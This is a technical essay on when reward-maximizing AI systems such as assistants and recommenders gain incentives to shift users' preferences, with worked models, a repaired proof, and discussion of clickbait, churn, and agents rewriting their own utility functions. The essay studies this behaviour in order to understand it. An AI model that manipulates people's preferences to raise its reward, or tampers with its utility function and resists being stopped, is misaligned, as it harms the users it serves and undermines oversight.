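The sailing plan beats every fixed rule from $H = 9$. Among all plans, another does better at 9, the sailing plan ties for best at 10, and it is the best from 11 onward. Backward recursion over all of the assistant's options confirms that 11 is the first horizon with an influence incentive.

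Here the error is only two weeks, but the argument as written doesn't rule out something worse. The assistant has two choices other than the course in each place, so four fixed rules avoid the course. If the rules may change from week to week, $4^H$ of them avoid it. The number of rivals therefore grows with $H$, and the largest $H_i$ might grow too. Some of these rivals don't have a long-run average. For example, if the assistant keeps Mina in town and at the coast for alternating stretches, each twice as long as the last, her average score never settles.

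The theorem is still true, and a bound on what any plan can earn without influence repairs the proof. Let $n$ be the number of world states, $m_{\text{old}}$ the best long-run average of a fixed rule in $\Pi_{\text{old}}$, and $R$ the highest score for any single step that leaves the person in $\theta_{\text{old}}$. Take any path of $H$ steps that never triggers the switch. Follow it from the start, and whenever it returns to a world state it has already visited, cut out the loop between the two visits. The agent could have gone round any of these loops forever, so none has a mean above $m_{\text{old}}$. The steps left over at the end never repeat a state, so there are at most $n - 1$ of them, and each earns at most $R$. Therefore

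$$\text{total without influence} \;\le\; H m_{\text{old}} + B, \qquad B = (n-1)(R - m_{\text{old}}).$$

Tranos and Proutiere split trajectories into cycles and a leftover path in the same way. The bound applies however the agent chose its actions, so it covers plans that depend on the time or the whole history. It also covers random plans, since their expected total is a weighted average of the totals of single paths.

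The influencing plan needs a bound in the other direction. Let $m_{\text{new}}$ be the long-run average of $\pi_k$. Because $\pi_k$ ends in a cycle, the amount by which its running total falls short of $m_{\text{new}}$ per step eventually repeats, so this shortfall has a largest value $C$. The plan earns at least $H m_{\text{new}} - C$. It beats every plan without influence whenever

$$H > \frac{B + C}{m_{\text{new}} - m_{\text{old}}}.$$

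This completes the proof, with a single horizon that works for all rivals. For Mina, $B = (2-1)(9-6) = 3$ and $C = 17$, so the bound is $20/2 = 10$. This guarantees an incentive from the eleventh week, which is when the incentive actually begins. In other models the formula may give a longer horizon than necessary, since few plans reach both limits.

A similar bound was already known for a different class of models. *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives it for MDPs in which the agent can get from any state to any other and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The best total reward over $T$ steps is at most $T$ times the best average reward per step, plus the diameter, which is the longest expected travel time between two states when the agent takes the quickest route. This bound allows random transitions. Rescaled to Mina's scores before the course, it gives $6H + 9$,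 whereas cutting out loops gives $6H + 3$.

### What each assumption does

The theorem requires a strict gap between the two averages. If they are equal, one-off gains and losses decide whether influence is optimal, and they can go either way. If Mina scored weeks of sailing at 6 instead of 8, the plan with the course would earn $6H - 13$, and influence would never be optimal. If she also scored the course at 10 instead of −10, the same plan would earn $6H + 7$, and influence would be optimal at every horizon of two weeks or more. Carroll and colleagues construct a tied case in which influence alternates forever between being optimal and not as the horizon grows.

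**Finiteness.** With infinitely many states, the conclusion can fail even when the gap is strictly positive. *Asymptotic Properties of Optimal Trajectories in Dynamic Programming* (Sorin, Venel and Vigeral, 2010) describes an example by Lehrer and Sorin in which the best plan for $2n$ steps earns 0 per step for the first $n$ steps and 1 per step for the rest. The theorem can fail in a model with the same pattern, where an agent can prepare for as many steps as it likes, earning nothing, and then collect 1 point per step for the same number of steps and nothing after that. The state has to record how long the agent has prepared, so there are infinitely many states. Any single plan for an endless future has a long-run average of 0, because the agent either prepares forever or runs out of points to collect.

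Now let the agent change the person's preferences at the first step, earning nothing at that step and ¼ at each later one. The theorem's inequality holds, since ¼ is more than 0. But an agent that knows the horizon can spend half of it preparing and half collecting. That earns at least $(H-1)/2$, while influence earns $(H-1)/4$, so influence never earns more, whatever the horizon.

The proof has a gap because the theorem's condition is about plans that run forever, while its conclusion is about plans made for a known end date. *Uniform value in Dynamic Programming* (Renault, 2008) distinguishes an agent who knows the length of a long horizon from one who doesn't, and shows that with finitely many states the two can secure the same average reward in the limit. That result offers another way to repair the proof, though it doesn't establish how long the horizon has to be.

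Deterministic transitions guarantee that an attempt at the switch succeeds. Suppose instead that the course wins Mina over half the time, and otherwise annoys her so much that she stops using the assistant and it earns nothing from then on. A successful switch still leads to an average of 8, compared with 6 if the assistant leaves her alone. But an attempt has an expected long-run average of only 4, so leaving her alone is better at every horizon. With random transitions, the comparison has to include the results of a failed attempt as well as the average in the new preference state.

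Assuming that the switch is one-way makes the proof easier to write. Since the person never returns to $\theta_{\text{old}}$, $\pi_k$ can follow one rule before the switch and another after it without conflict. The repaired proof doesn't need this assumption if the agent can tell that it has already made the switch once, for example by counting steps. The bound on plans without influence stays the same, but the average after the switch has to include any relapses and the reward lost in reversing them.

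Bob's shift can be undone, because doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His case is therefore not a 2-reward DR-MDP, and Theorem 1 as stated doesn't apply to it, but influence is still optimal for him from $H = 3$. The repaired argument gives the same answer. Bob has one world state, so $B = 0$. Showing him the content at every step earns $100H - 200$, so $C = 200$, and the bound is $200/(100 - 10) \approx 2.2$. The argument works here because Bob, once converted, gives a score of 100 to the same action that keeps him converted. If keeping him converted had required something he disliked, the average reward after the switch would have been lower, perhaps below 10.

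### Influence without a higher average

The condition is not necessary even in models that do have a one-way switch. Return to Mina, and suppose that she scored the course at 10 beforehand but scored every week after it at 0. The long-run average after the switch would be 0 against 6 without it, so the theorem's condition would fail by a wide margin. The assistant could still keep her in town until two weeks before the end, then send her to the coast and on to the course. That earns $6(H-2) + 9 + 10 = 6H + 7$, which beats the $6H + 3$ available without influence at every horizon from two weeks on. (This counts a change caused by the last action as influence.)

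An incentive of this kind comes from a single reward near the end, so it doesn't show up in long-run averages. A designer who checks the averages and finds no gap has therefore ruled out only those incentives for influence that grow with the horizon.

### How long, how common and whether an agent would find it

Under Theorem 1, a long enough horizon exists, but the theorem doesn't give its length. Calculating a length from the repaired proof requires knowing the scores and transitions, and the result grows without limit as the gap shrinks. Suppose that Mina scored weeks at the coast after the course at 6.01 instead of 8. The condition would still hold, with a gap of 0.01, but influence would first be the better choice at a horizon of 1,603 weeks, or almost 31 years, instead of 11 weeks. The theorem doesn't distinguish between these cases, although only the 11-week case would matter to someone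 who trains an assistant on episodes of a few months.

The theorem also doesn't establish how often the gap is positive in practice. Carroll and colleagues describe its conditions as weak, and there is some reason to agree. Exact ties between averages should be rare, so in a model that meets the other conditions, either the person already has the preferences that yield more reward or the gap is positive. But ties may be common on scales that give each self the same score when satisfied, as two of the scales for Bob do, so whether the no-ties condition is weak depends on how the designer sets the scores. No measurements of real people so far support the claim that the conditions are weak, either. The paper's examples are invented, and Carroll and colleagues leave more realistic settings with human data to future work.

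An agent may also fail to find an optimal policy. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, show how hard the search can be even when the model is known and deterministic. They study Howard's policy iteration, a classical method that evaluates the current policy and then switches every state at once to the action that looks best. They construct models, with at most four actions per state, in which the number of rounds needed before any state reaches its best long-run average grows exponentially with the number of states. They also prove that changing only the most promising state in each round keeps the number of rounds within a polynomial bound, so the exponential growth comes from Howard's method rather than the problem itself. An agent that learns by trial and error must also discover the transitions, and it may never try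 the influence action often enough, or for long enough, to learn that it leads to more reward.

This is only partly reassuring, because a suboptimal agent can also influence people at a shorter horizon than an optimal one would. With nine weeks to plan, the best course for Mina's assistant is to keep her in town and finish with a trip to the coast, which earns 57. An assistant that can follow only fixed rules can't carry out that plan. Its best remaining options are keeping her in town throughout, which earns 54, and sending her on the sailing course, which earns 55, so it sends her on the course.

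## Which preferences can be reached and kept

Theorem 1 applies when an attempt to change the person's preferences always works and nothing undoes the change. Few real attempts are so reliable, because the person may resist, return to their old preferences later, or stop using the system. Whether influence is still optimal depends on how likely each outcome is and how long the new preferences last.

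### Reaching a preference state and staying there

Carroll and colleagues call a preference state $\theta$ reachable if some policy $\pi$ gives it a nonzero chance of occurring at some step $t$, that is, if $P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi) > 0$. This condition is weak, since a state is reachable even if it occurs in only one attempt in a million, or if the person would enter it without any help. If someone's moods change in ways the agent can't affect, every one of those moods is still reachable. Carroll and colleagues call the reward uninfluenceable in such a model, because every policy produces the natural reward evolution.

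A preference state is absorbing if a person who enters it never leaves, whatever the agent does. The new state in Theorem 1 is absorbing, but Bob's influenced state lasts only as long as the system keeps showing him the content.

*Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (Ashok, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2017) defines an end component of an MDP as a set of states, together with some of the actions available in them. None of those actions leads outside the set, so an agent that uses only them stays inside it, and the agent can use them to get from any state in the set to any other. An end component is maximal if no larger one contains it. Here a state is a pair of a world state and a preference state. Bob's whole model is a single maximal end component, since the system can move him back and forth any number of times. Mina's has two, one before the sailing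 course and one after it.

Let $v(M)$ be the best long-run average reward the agent can earn while staying inside a maximal end component $M$. The best long-run average from a starting state $x$ is then

$$v(x) = \max_\pi \sum_{M} P^\pi_x(\text{the process eventually stays in } M \text{ forever}) \cdot v(M).$$

*Expected Window Mean-Payoff* (2018) notes that, whatever the agent does, the process ends up in one maximal end component with probability 1. This is why the probabilities in the sum add up to 1. Over a very long run, the agent therefore compares the sets of states it can enter and remain in, weighting each by its chance of ending up there.

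As in the proof of Theorem 1, rewards on the way to a set do not affect the comparison. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) proves that in any finite model, an agent that discounts later rewards will choose a policy with the best long-run average reward if its discount factor is close enough to 1.

*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026) uses a similar decomposition to find good policies. It treats each region as a single point where the agent can either stop, earning the region's best average reward forever, or leave by a particular action. The agent can undo its mistakes if every state can be reached from every other, but otherwise it may enter a worse region and be unable to return.

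### An example with three preference states

Suppose a film service plans each week for Omar, a casual viewer. His usual films leave his tastes unchanged, and he scores a week of them at 6. The service can instead show him a week of silent films, which he scores at 2. This has a 60% chance of making him a silent-film enthusiast and a 40% chance of making him bored with all films, and either change is permanent. He would score every week at 10 as an enthusiast and at 1 if bored.

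If the service leaves Omar's tastes alone, it averages 6. If it shows him the silent films, its expected long-run average is $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 1 = 6.4$, so the gamble is better over a long enough run. If the chance of success were below 5/9, or about 56%, the service would do better to leave his tastes alone, even though an enthusiast would still give the highest scores.

Suppose that the enthusiasm always gives way to boredom after 20 weeks. (Omar's preference state must then record how many weeks have passed.) The service can still make him an enthusiast but can no longer keep him one, so the long-run average after the silent films is 1 whether or not they win him over. If the future is endless, the service should keep showing him his usual films. If the end date is known, the service has another small incentive near the end that long-run averages don't show. It can wait until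 21 weeks remain and then show him the silent films, which earns an expected $2 + 20 \times 6.4 = 130$ over those weeks, compared with 126 from his usual films.

Yu and Heidt observe that their decomposition depends only on which transitions are possible, not on the rewards or the exact probabilities. The same is true of end components. A designer could therefore work out which preferences a system can keep a person in without first deciding how to compare scores from different selves.

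The designer would still have to know the transitions. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning the reward functions from a large and varied group of people, and the transitions from records of how people changed. This assumes that different people can share a preference state, that people in the same state respond in the same way, and that the data cover every state. But a new system might put people in a state that nobody has entered before, which the data won't cover.

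A system that learns by trial and error has a related problem when changes are permanent. If the film service makes Omar bored with films, it can't use him to learn what scores an enthusiast would have given. Yu and Heidt note that a learner may need several separate runs for this reason. A service with millions of users can get these runs by trying the silent films on other people.

### Attempts that fail and changes that wear off

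The effect of uncertainty is easiest to see with two preference states. The agent earns $b$ per step from the best plan that doesn't try to change the person's preferences. When it does try, it earns $b - c$ for that step and succeeds with probability $p$, and a failed attempt changes nothing. After a success, it earns $b + g$ per step, and after each of those steps the person reverts to the old state with probability $q$. Suppose the agent can see which state the person is in.

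If $q = 0$, any positive $p$ is enough in the long run. The agent can keep trying until it succeeds, which takes $1/p$ attempts on average, and it then earns $b + g$ forever. A low $p$ only lengthens the horizon it needs. With $H$ steps left, a single attempt costs $c$ and has a chance $p$ of bringing in $g$ at each of the other $H - 1$ steps, so the first attempt becomes worthwhile when

$$p(H-1)g > c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad H > 1 + \frac{c}{pg}.$$

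With $p = 1$, this is the earlier break-even formula for a one-step shift. For Bob's numbers, $c = 110$ and $g = 90$, an attempt that always works is worthwhile when $H$ is at least 3. The threshold rises to 4 if the attempt works half the time, and to 124 if it works 1% of the time.

If $q$ is positive, the agent has to pay for the change again each time it wears off. A success costs $c/p$ on average and lasts $1/q$ steps on average, so it brings in $g/q$. Influence pays in the long run only if $g/q > c/p$, which is the same as

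$$pg > qc.$$

We can also derive this from the share of time the person spends in each state. If the agent makes an attempt whenever the person is in the old state, the person spends a fraction $p/(p+q)$ of the time in the new one, and the long-run average is

$$b + \frac{pg - qc}{p+q}.$$

A longer horizon can't make a shift that fails this test worthwhile. The expected gain from one attempt is less than $pg/q$ however many steps remain, so if $pg/q$ is no more than $c$, the agent should never make the first attempt.

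The table applies these formulas to a variant of Bob's case in which half of all attempts succeed and Bob reverts at random, regardless of what the system shows him. The system earns 10 per step if it leaves him alone.

| Chance of reverting per step ($q$) | Share of time influenced | Long-run average from repeated attempts | Influence pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 | from $H = 4$ |
| 0.1 | 83% | 66.7 | from $H = 4$ |
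| 0.3 | 63% | 25 | from $H = 5$ |
| 0.4 | 56% | 11.1 | from $H = 9$ |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | never |

At $q = 0.1$, $pg$ is 45 and $qc$ is 11, so the shift pays. At $q = 0.5$, $qc$ rises to 55 and the shift loses money at every horizon. The result changes at $q = 45/110$, or about 41%, where $qc$ equals $pg$.

The agent may have some control over $q$. Suppose Bob would revert half the time, but the system can prevent this with reminders that he finds tedious, which lower its reward by $u$ points per step. A successful shift then gains the system $90 - u$ points per step for as long as the reminders continue, so influence is the better choice in the long run for any $u$ below 90. In the original example, $u$ is zero, because influenced Bob likes the content that keeps him converted. A low relapse rate among people who use a system may therefore be partly due to the system, and a high rate among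 people who have stopped using it is weak evidence that the system would do better not to influence them.

### People who leave

A failed attempt can do more damage if the person stops using the system. Suppose that an attempt drives the person away with probability $\delta$, after which the agent earns nothing, and otherwise succeeds for good. The departed person is in an absorbing state worth 0, so the long-run average from an attempt is $(1-\delta)(b+g)$. This is more than $b$ when

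$$(1-\delta)g > \delta b, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \delta < \frac{g}{b+g}.$$

With $b = 100$ and $g = 10$, the agent should make the attempt only if $\delta$ is below about 9%, because an agent that is already doing well with the person would risk a lot for a small gain. With Bob's numbers, $b = 10$ and $g = 90$, the system could accept any risk below 90%.

If some attempts fail without driving the person away, the agent can try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, drives the person away with probability $\delta$, and otherwise changes nothing. An agent that keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability $p/(p+\delta)$. The condition then becomes $pg > \delta b$. For $b = 100$, $g = 10$ and $p = 0.1$, $\delta$ must be below 1%.

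These conditions depend on where zero falls on the scoring scale. When the system was certain to keep Bob for the whole episode, adding the same number to all his scores made no difference. It does make a difference now that he can leave, because he contributes 0 after leaving, whatever number we add. If we add 1,000 to every score, $g$ is still 90 but $b$ is 1,010, and the acceptable risk falls from 90% to about 8%.

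If the new preferences always wear off eventually and every attempt to renew them might make the person leave, an agent that keeps trying will eventually lose the person. Its long-run average reward is then 0, so if $b$ is positive, it does better not to try to change the preferences at all. With a fixed horizon, it may still gain from an attempt near the end, when it has little reward left to lose if the person leaves.

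Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences*, study a recommender whose users leave the first time they dislike something. Each user belongs to one of several types with fixed tastes, and the recommender doesn't know which. In one example, there are two equally likely types. The first type likes category A 95% of the time and the second only 10%, while both like category B about 80% of the time. Category B is the safer first recommendation, but always recommending it gets only about 4 likes per user. Always recommending category A gets about 9.6, because although almost half of all users leave after the first recommendation, the rest stay for a long time.

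Nobody's tastes change in Keinan and Ben-Porat's model, but it shows that a system may accept losing many users for the sake of those who remain. The same reasoning applies to influence, and makes a shift more attractive than the formula for $\delta$ implies. Suppose a user likes 90% of recommendations now, would like 95% after a shift, and leaves at the first dislike. The expected number of likes before the user leaves is $0.9/0.1 = 9$ now and $0.95/0.05 = 19$ after the shift. If the attempt is itself a recommendation, which the user either likes and changes or, with probability $\delta$, dislikes and leaves, its expected value is $20(1-\delta)$. That beats 9 for any $\delta$ below 55%. The earlier formula, with $b = 0.9$ and $g = 0.05$, gives a limit of only about 5%, because it assumes that a user who survives the attempt never leaves. Since everyone eventually leaves in Keinan and Ben-Porat's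 model, every policy has a long-run average of 0 and the comparison has to use totals. The chance that the user stays for another step acts much like a discount factor.

Users can also resist without leaving. In Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, a user has an opinion between −1 and 1 and decides at each step whether to click on a recommendation. A click pulls the opinion towards the recommended content. Without a click, the opinion drifts back towards the innate opinion $x_0$ that the user started with. After a click, the new opinion is

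$$x_k = \alpha x_0 + \beta x_{k-1} + (1-\alpha-\beta)u_{k-1},$$

where $u_{k-1}$ is the position of the content, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the pull of the innate and the latest opinion.

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh work out where a user's opinion ends up if the platform recommends the same content $u_0$ forever. If the user always clicks, the opinion approaches $\eta x_0 + (1-\eta)u_0$, where $\eta = \alpha/(1-\beta)$. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.2$, $\eta$ is one half, so a user who starts firmly against an issue (−1) and sees only content in favour of it (+1) ends up neutral. If the user clicks less and less and eventually stops, they return to their innate opinion. A third kind of user clicks less only when their opinion has moved further than a certain tolerance, and ends up within that tolerance of where they began.

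In the two-state model, these users control $q$. The platform can move their opinion but can keep it there only while they cooperate, and when they don't, they lose some of the benefit of the content. However, the analysis holds the platform's recommendation fixed, so it doesn't show what a platform that planned ahead would do. In the model it uses, such a platform would have no incentive to influence anyone, because its reward for a click depends only on how close the content is to the user's current opinion. For a user who always clicks, it could earn the maximum reward at every step by recommending content that matches their innate opinion, and their opinion would never move. The platform would gain from shifting opinions only if some were worth more to it than others, for example because it had better content to match them.

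### People who would have changed anyway

So far the person has stayed in the old state unless the agent intervened. Suppose instead that Bob's influenced state is absorbing, and that natural Bob has a probability $d$ of becoming a conspiracy theorist at each step without the system's influence. The system will then earn an average of 100 per step in the long run whether or not it converts him, though it may still gain by making the change happen sooner.

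While it waits, the system earns $g$ less per step than it will after the change, and the wait lasts $1/d$ steps on average. If it makes attempts instead, it earns $c + g$ less per step for an average of $1/p$ steps. Over a long horizon, speeding up the change therefore pays if

$$\frac{c+g}{p} < \frac{g}{d}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad d < \frac{pg}{c+g}.$$

If an attempt always works on Bob, the system does better by converting him only when $d$ is below $90/200 = 45\%$. When $d$ is 10%, the system loses 900 points on average by waiting and 200 by converting him, so converting him gains it 700. When $d$ is 50%, it loses only 180 by waiting, so it should let him change by himself. The gain of 700 in the first case hardly depends on the length of the horizon, but the gain from a lasting change that would never have happened naturally keeps growing as the horizon gets longer.

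Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, speeding up a change counts as influence because it alters the probabilities of the whole sequence of preference states. Under their narrower working definition, there is an incentive to influence someone towards a state only if that state is the most likely one at the end under any optimal policy but not under inaction. If Bob would probably have become a conspiracy theorist by the end anyway, an incentive to convert him early doesn't meet the narrower definition, even though he would spend more of his life as one.

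The agent has a stronger incentive to intervene when the person would naturally drift away from a state that is easy to satisfy. Suppose the person starts in such a state and would leave it permanently if left alone, and the agent can prevent this by giving up $u$ in reward per step. Preventing the drift then earns $g - u$ more per step for the rest of the episode. If $u$ is below $g$, this advantage grows with the horizon, as it does for a lasting shift.

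### When every preference is available for free

In the limiting case, the agent can bring about any preferences it likes without giving anything up. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this case for an agent that changes its own goals. At each step $t$, the agent chooses an action in the world and the utility function $u_{t+1}$ it will have next. A utility function gives every possible history a number from 0 to 1. In the paper's example, the designers of a chess-playing agent want it to win games, but a bug in the text interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

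Whether it would do so depends on how it values the future. Everitt and colleagues call an agent hedonistic if it scores each step by the utility function it has just chosen. Writing $h_k$ for the history up to and including step $k$, the hedonistic value function is

$$V^{\text{he}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)\right].$$

Everitt and colleagues prove in Theorem 14 that this agent acts optimally if it chooses the utility function $u' = 1$ at every step. No step can have a value above 1, so no policy can have a value above $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. Always choosing $u'$ achieves exactly that value, whatever the agent does in the world. They warn that in the worst case, such an agent would care only about surviving to keep receiving maximum utility, and could be hard to stop.

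A realistic agent, in their terminology, scores the whole future by its present utility function and correctly predicts that its later self will act on whatever utility function it has by then:

$$V^{\text{re}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\right].$$

If the chess agent values the future in this way, it leaves its utility function alone, because a later self that was satisfied with any move would win fewer games. More generally, Theorem 16 shows that if the agent's initial policy is optimal for the realistic value function, every later policy it adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function, though the agent may still modify itself. The guarantee covers only histories that the agent's own choices can lead to, so a modified policy might act badly in situations that should never arise.

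Both parts of the realistic definition matter. Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that uses its present utility function but does not predict how a modification will change its later actions. This agent is indifferent to whether it modifies itself, and could damage itself by accident.

Theorem 14 carries over to a person's preferences with little change if the agent can produce any preferences without giving up any reward. Suppose the person's scores run from 0 to 1. Real-time reward scores the first step by the person's initial preferences, whereas the hedonistic value function would already use the new ones, but this affects only that step. The agent can take whatever action the person currently scores highest, move them at the same time to a state in which they score everything at 1, and earn the maximum from then on. In the notation for uncertain attempts, this is a shift with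 $p = 1$, $c = 0$ and $q = 0$. However, the agent has no influence incentive if it can already earn 1 at every step by serving the person's existing preferences.

The assumption of free choice is much less plausible for people. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their model overestimates the agent's ability to modify itself, but argue that this is harmless for Theorem 16, since an agent that refrains when it could make any modification will also refrain when it has fewer options. The same reasoning doesn't work for Theorem 14, because taking away options may remove the one that made influence optimal. Nobody knows how to make a person score every possible event at the maximum, and if the best preferences the agent can produce are only slightly easier to satisfy, the effort and risks of changing them may outweigh the gain.

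Their model also leaves out other people who might change the utility function back, and in it the world responds the same way whichever utility function the agent has. Neither simplification holds for people. Friends and later experience may restore someone's old preferences, which makes $q$ positive. Someone with new preferences also behaves differently, and may cancel a subscription or refuse to cooperate. In a DR-MDP, the transition function can include both effects.

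Theorem 16 carries over less well. A realistic agent protects its utility function because its later self would act on a new one. If an agent scores everything by a person's initial preferences, changing the person doesn't change what the agent pursues, so it lacks this reason to leave their preferences alone. It will avoid the change only if the changed person would get in the way of what they originally wanted. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. An agent that scored everything by his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

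## How the length of the horizon changes the answer

A designer can rarely choose how a person's tastes respond to an agent, but can often choose how many steps of reward to add up in training. Researchers have disagreed about which horizon makes influence less likely. Carroll and colleagues report that Krueger and colleagues (2020) and an earlier paper by Carroll (2023) argued for keeping systems myopic, meaning that they consider only immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues (2022) and Everitt and colleagues (2021) gave examples in which even a one-step horizon creates an incentive to influence the person. Chen, in a 2019 case study of YouTube's recommender, suggested that a longer horizon can remove some incentives. These positions are compatible because lengthening the horizon has several effects, some of which encourage influence while others discourage it.

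### What a longer horizon does

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist only after five showings in a row, a system trained on four-step episodes can't convert him, so training can't reinforce converting him. But a short horizon can't prevent influence that takes one step.

A longer horizon also gives the agent more time to recover the reward it loses by influencing the person, as happens with the original Bob once there are three steps.

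Finally, a longer horizon can expose delayed harm. If influence raises reward now and lowers it later, an agent that adds up reward over only a few steps misses the loss. A longer horizon helps only if the harm eventually lowers the reward. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) models a recommender that never leads users directly to harmful content but can change how likely they are to consume it by changing their interests. The paper shows that maximizing the click-through rate alone can shift users' preferences towards harm. If those users click as often as before, counting their clicks over a longer period won't reveal the problem.

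Carroll and colleagues identify these three effects, all of which concern the influencing plan. The best harmless plan can also depend on the horizon. Suppose the system can also give natural Bob woodworking lessons, which don't change his preferences. He scores each of five lessons at 10 and every later step of woodworking at 150. For horizons above five, this plan gives a total reward of $150H - 700$, while converting him gives $100H - 200$. Conversion is the best plan from $H = 3$ to $H = 9$, the two tie at 10, and woodworking is better from 11 onward. Here a longer horizon removes the incentive to influence Bob without exposing any harm from influence, because the lessons take time to lead to higher scores.

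With a horizon of one step, an agent that maximizes real-time reward takes the action that the person currently scores highest, and influences them if that action happens to change them. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist, for example, a one-step system would keep showing him conspiracy content, which would prevent him from returning to his natural state.

A one-step agent also has no reason to avoid influence when all its actions score the same. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. An assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three or four. With one step, every action earns the same real-time reward, but with two or more, leaving him alone is best.

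### Three regimes

Carroll and colleagues define a kind of influence as a particular change in preferences that would not happen under inaction. At any given horizon, it falls into one of three regimes:

- Impossible: no policy can bring the change about.
- Possible but not optimal: some policy can bring it about, but no optimal policy does.
- Optimal: at least one optimal policy brings it about.

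The last regime is slightly broader than an influence incentive, which exists only when every optimal policy influences the person. With a horizon of one step, frightening Charlie is optimal, but so is leaving him alone, so there is no influence incentive.

As the horizon grows, a kind of influence can move from one regime to another. The table shows some of these sequences of regimes. A change caused by the last action counts as influence.

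| Case | Impossible | Possible but not optimal | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, if his influenced self scored everything at −100 | never | every horizon | never |
| Bob, with the original scores | never | 1–2 steps | 3 or more |
| Bob, if conversion takes five showings | 1–4 steps | 5–11 steps | 12 or more |

Carroll and colleagues expect the pattern in the bottom row to be common, and think that sequences with more than four stages will be very rare in practice. Once a kind of influence is possible, it stays possible at longer horizons, because the agent can take the same steps and then carry on. "Impossible" can therefore only come first, and after that the other two regimes alternate. This allows fifteen sequences with up to four stages, but Carroll and colleagues list only twelve and present the list as complete.

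The list omits a pattern in which influence goes from optimal to not optimal and back to optimal as the horizon grows. Suppose that leaving a person alone earns 1 per step, while influence earns 3 at the first step, −3 at the second and 4 at each later one. Over one, two and three steps, influence earns totals of 3, 0 and 4, while inaction earns 1, 2 and 3. Influence is therefore optimal at $H = 1$, not at $H = 2$, and optimal again from $H = 3$. A designer who checked only the first two horizons might wrongly conclude that longer ones are safe.

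### Clickbait

Clickbait is the standard example of influence that a short-sighted system would choose. In Carroll and colleagues' version, a recommender can show a reader ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait brings a higher reward at first, but it leaves the reader disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. Carroll and colleagues treat showing news as the do-nothing action because a feed ranked by upvotes would probably show it by default, though they call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

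Suppose a trusting reader scores news at 10 and clickbait at 12. A disillusioned reader scores news at 6 and clickbait at 1, and stays disillusioned.

| Steps | News throughout | Clickbait first, then news | News, then clickbait at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | 18 | 22 |
| 10 | 100 | 66 | 102 |

When an episode has one step, clickbait is the best choice. When it has two or more, opening with clickbait loses more reward later than it gains at first, but the best plan still ends with it, because the episode is over before the reader's disillusionment can lower any score. Carroll and colleagues give an optimal policy of the same form for episodes of a fixed length, with news until the last step and then clickbait. They nevertheless classify clickbait as influence that stops being optimal at longer horizons. This classification is right for a system that looks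 a fixed number of steps ahead each time it chooses, since it never reaches a last step.

We can show more generally when a longer horizon fails to remove an incentive. Suppose that the best plan without influence earns the same reward $r$ at every step and leaves both the person and the world as they were. Suppose also that some influencing plan earns $D$ points more than this over $n$ steps, with $D$ positive. For any longer horizon $H$, the agent can follow the harmless plan for $H - n$ steps and then carry out the influencing plan. It earns

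$$(H-n)r + (nr + D) = Hr + D,$$

which is more than the $Hr$ available without influence. In a model of this type, an influence incentive that exists at one horizon therefore exists at every longer one. A longer horizon can postpone the influence but can't remove it. For clickbait, $n = 1$ and $D = 2$.

Postponing influence until the end of an episode may do little good if the person comes back. Suppose each episode is one session of ten steps, and the same reader has ten sessions. A system that treats every session separately ends the first with clickbait and earns 102. The reader then no longer trusts it, so it earns 60 in each of the other nine. Its total is 642, whereas showing only news would have earned 1,000.

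There is some evidence that longer horizons help with clickbait. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and tested them successfully. But the agent has to learn that clickbait lowers later rewards, and this effect may be hard to detect. *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey, notes that readers disappointed by a clickbait headline may not trust such recommendations in future, but that researchers have studied long-term effects much less than short-term ones. It describes a company that struggled to trace long-term effects to changes in its recommender, partly because retention was already high and it needed large samples of users.

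### Influence that is optimal only at medium horizons

An incentive to influence the person can appear as the horizon grows and then disappear again if the agent can't delay influencing them. Carroll and colleagues describe a model where the agent's first action commits it for the whole episode, so it has only two policies. It can do nothing throughout, which earns a reward of 1 per step, or influence the person throughout.

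Influence earns −10 at each of the first two steps, and the person's preferences change at the end of the second. Numbering the steps from 0, the reward at each later step $t$ is $11 - t$. It is therefore 9 at the third step, 8 at the fourth, and one point less at each step after that, as if the appeal of the new preferences were wearing off. For horizons of two or more, the total is

$$-20 + \sum_{t=2}^{H-1}(11-t) = -\tfrac12 H^2 + \tfrac{23}{2}H - 41.$$

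Inaction earns $H$. Influence is therefore better when

$$-\tfrac12 H^2 + \tfrac{21}{2}H - 41 > 0.$$

The left-hand side is zero at $H = (21 \pm \sqrt{113})/2$, or about 5.2 and 15.8, and positive between those values, so influence is optimal at whole-number horizons from 6 to 15.

| Steps | Inaction | Influence | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −10 | Impossible |
| 2 | 2 | −20 | Possible but not optimal |
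| 5 | 5 | 4 | Possible but not optimal |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | Optimal |
| 10 | 10 | 24 | Optimal |
| 15 | 15 | 19 | Optimal |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | Possible but not optimal |

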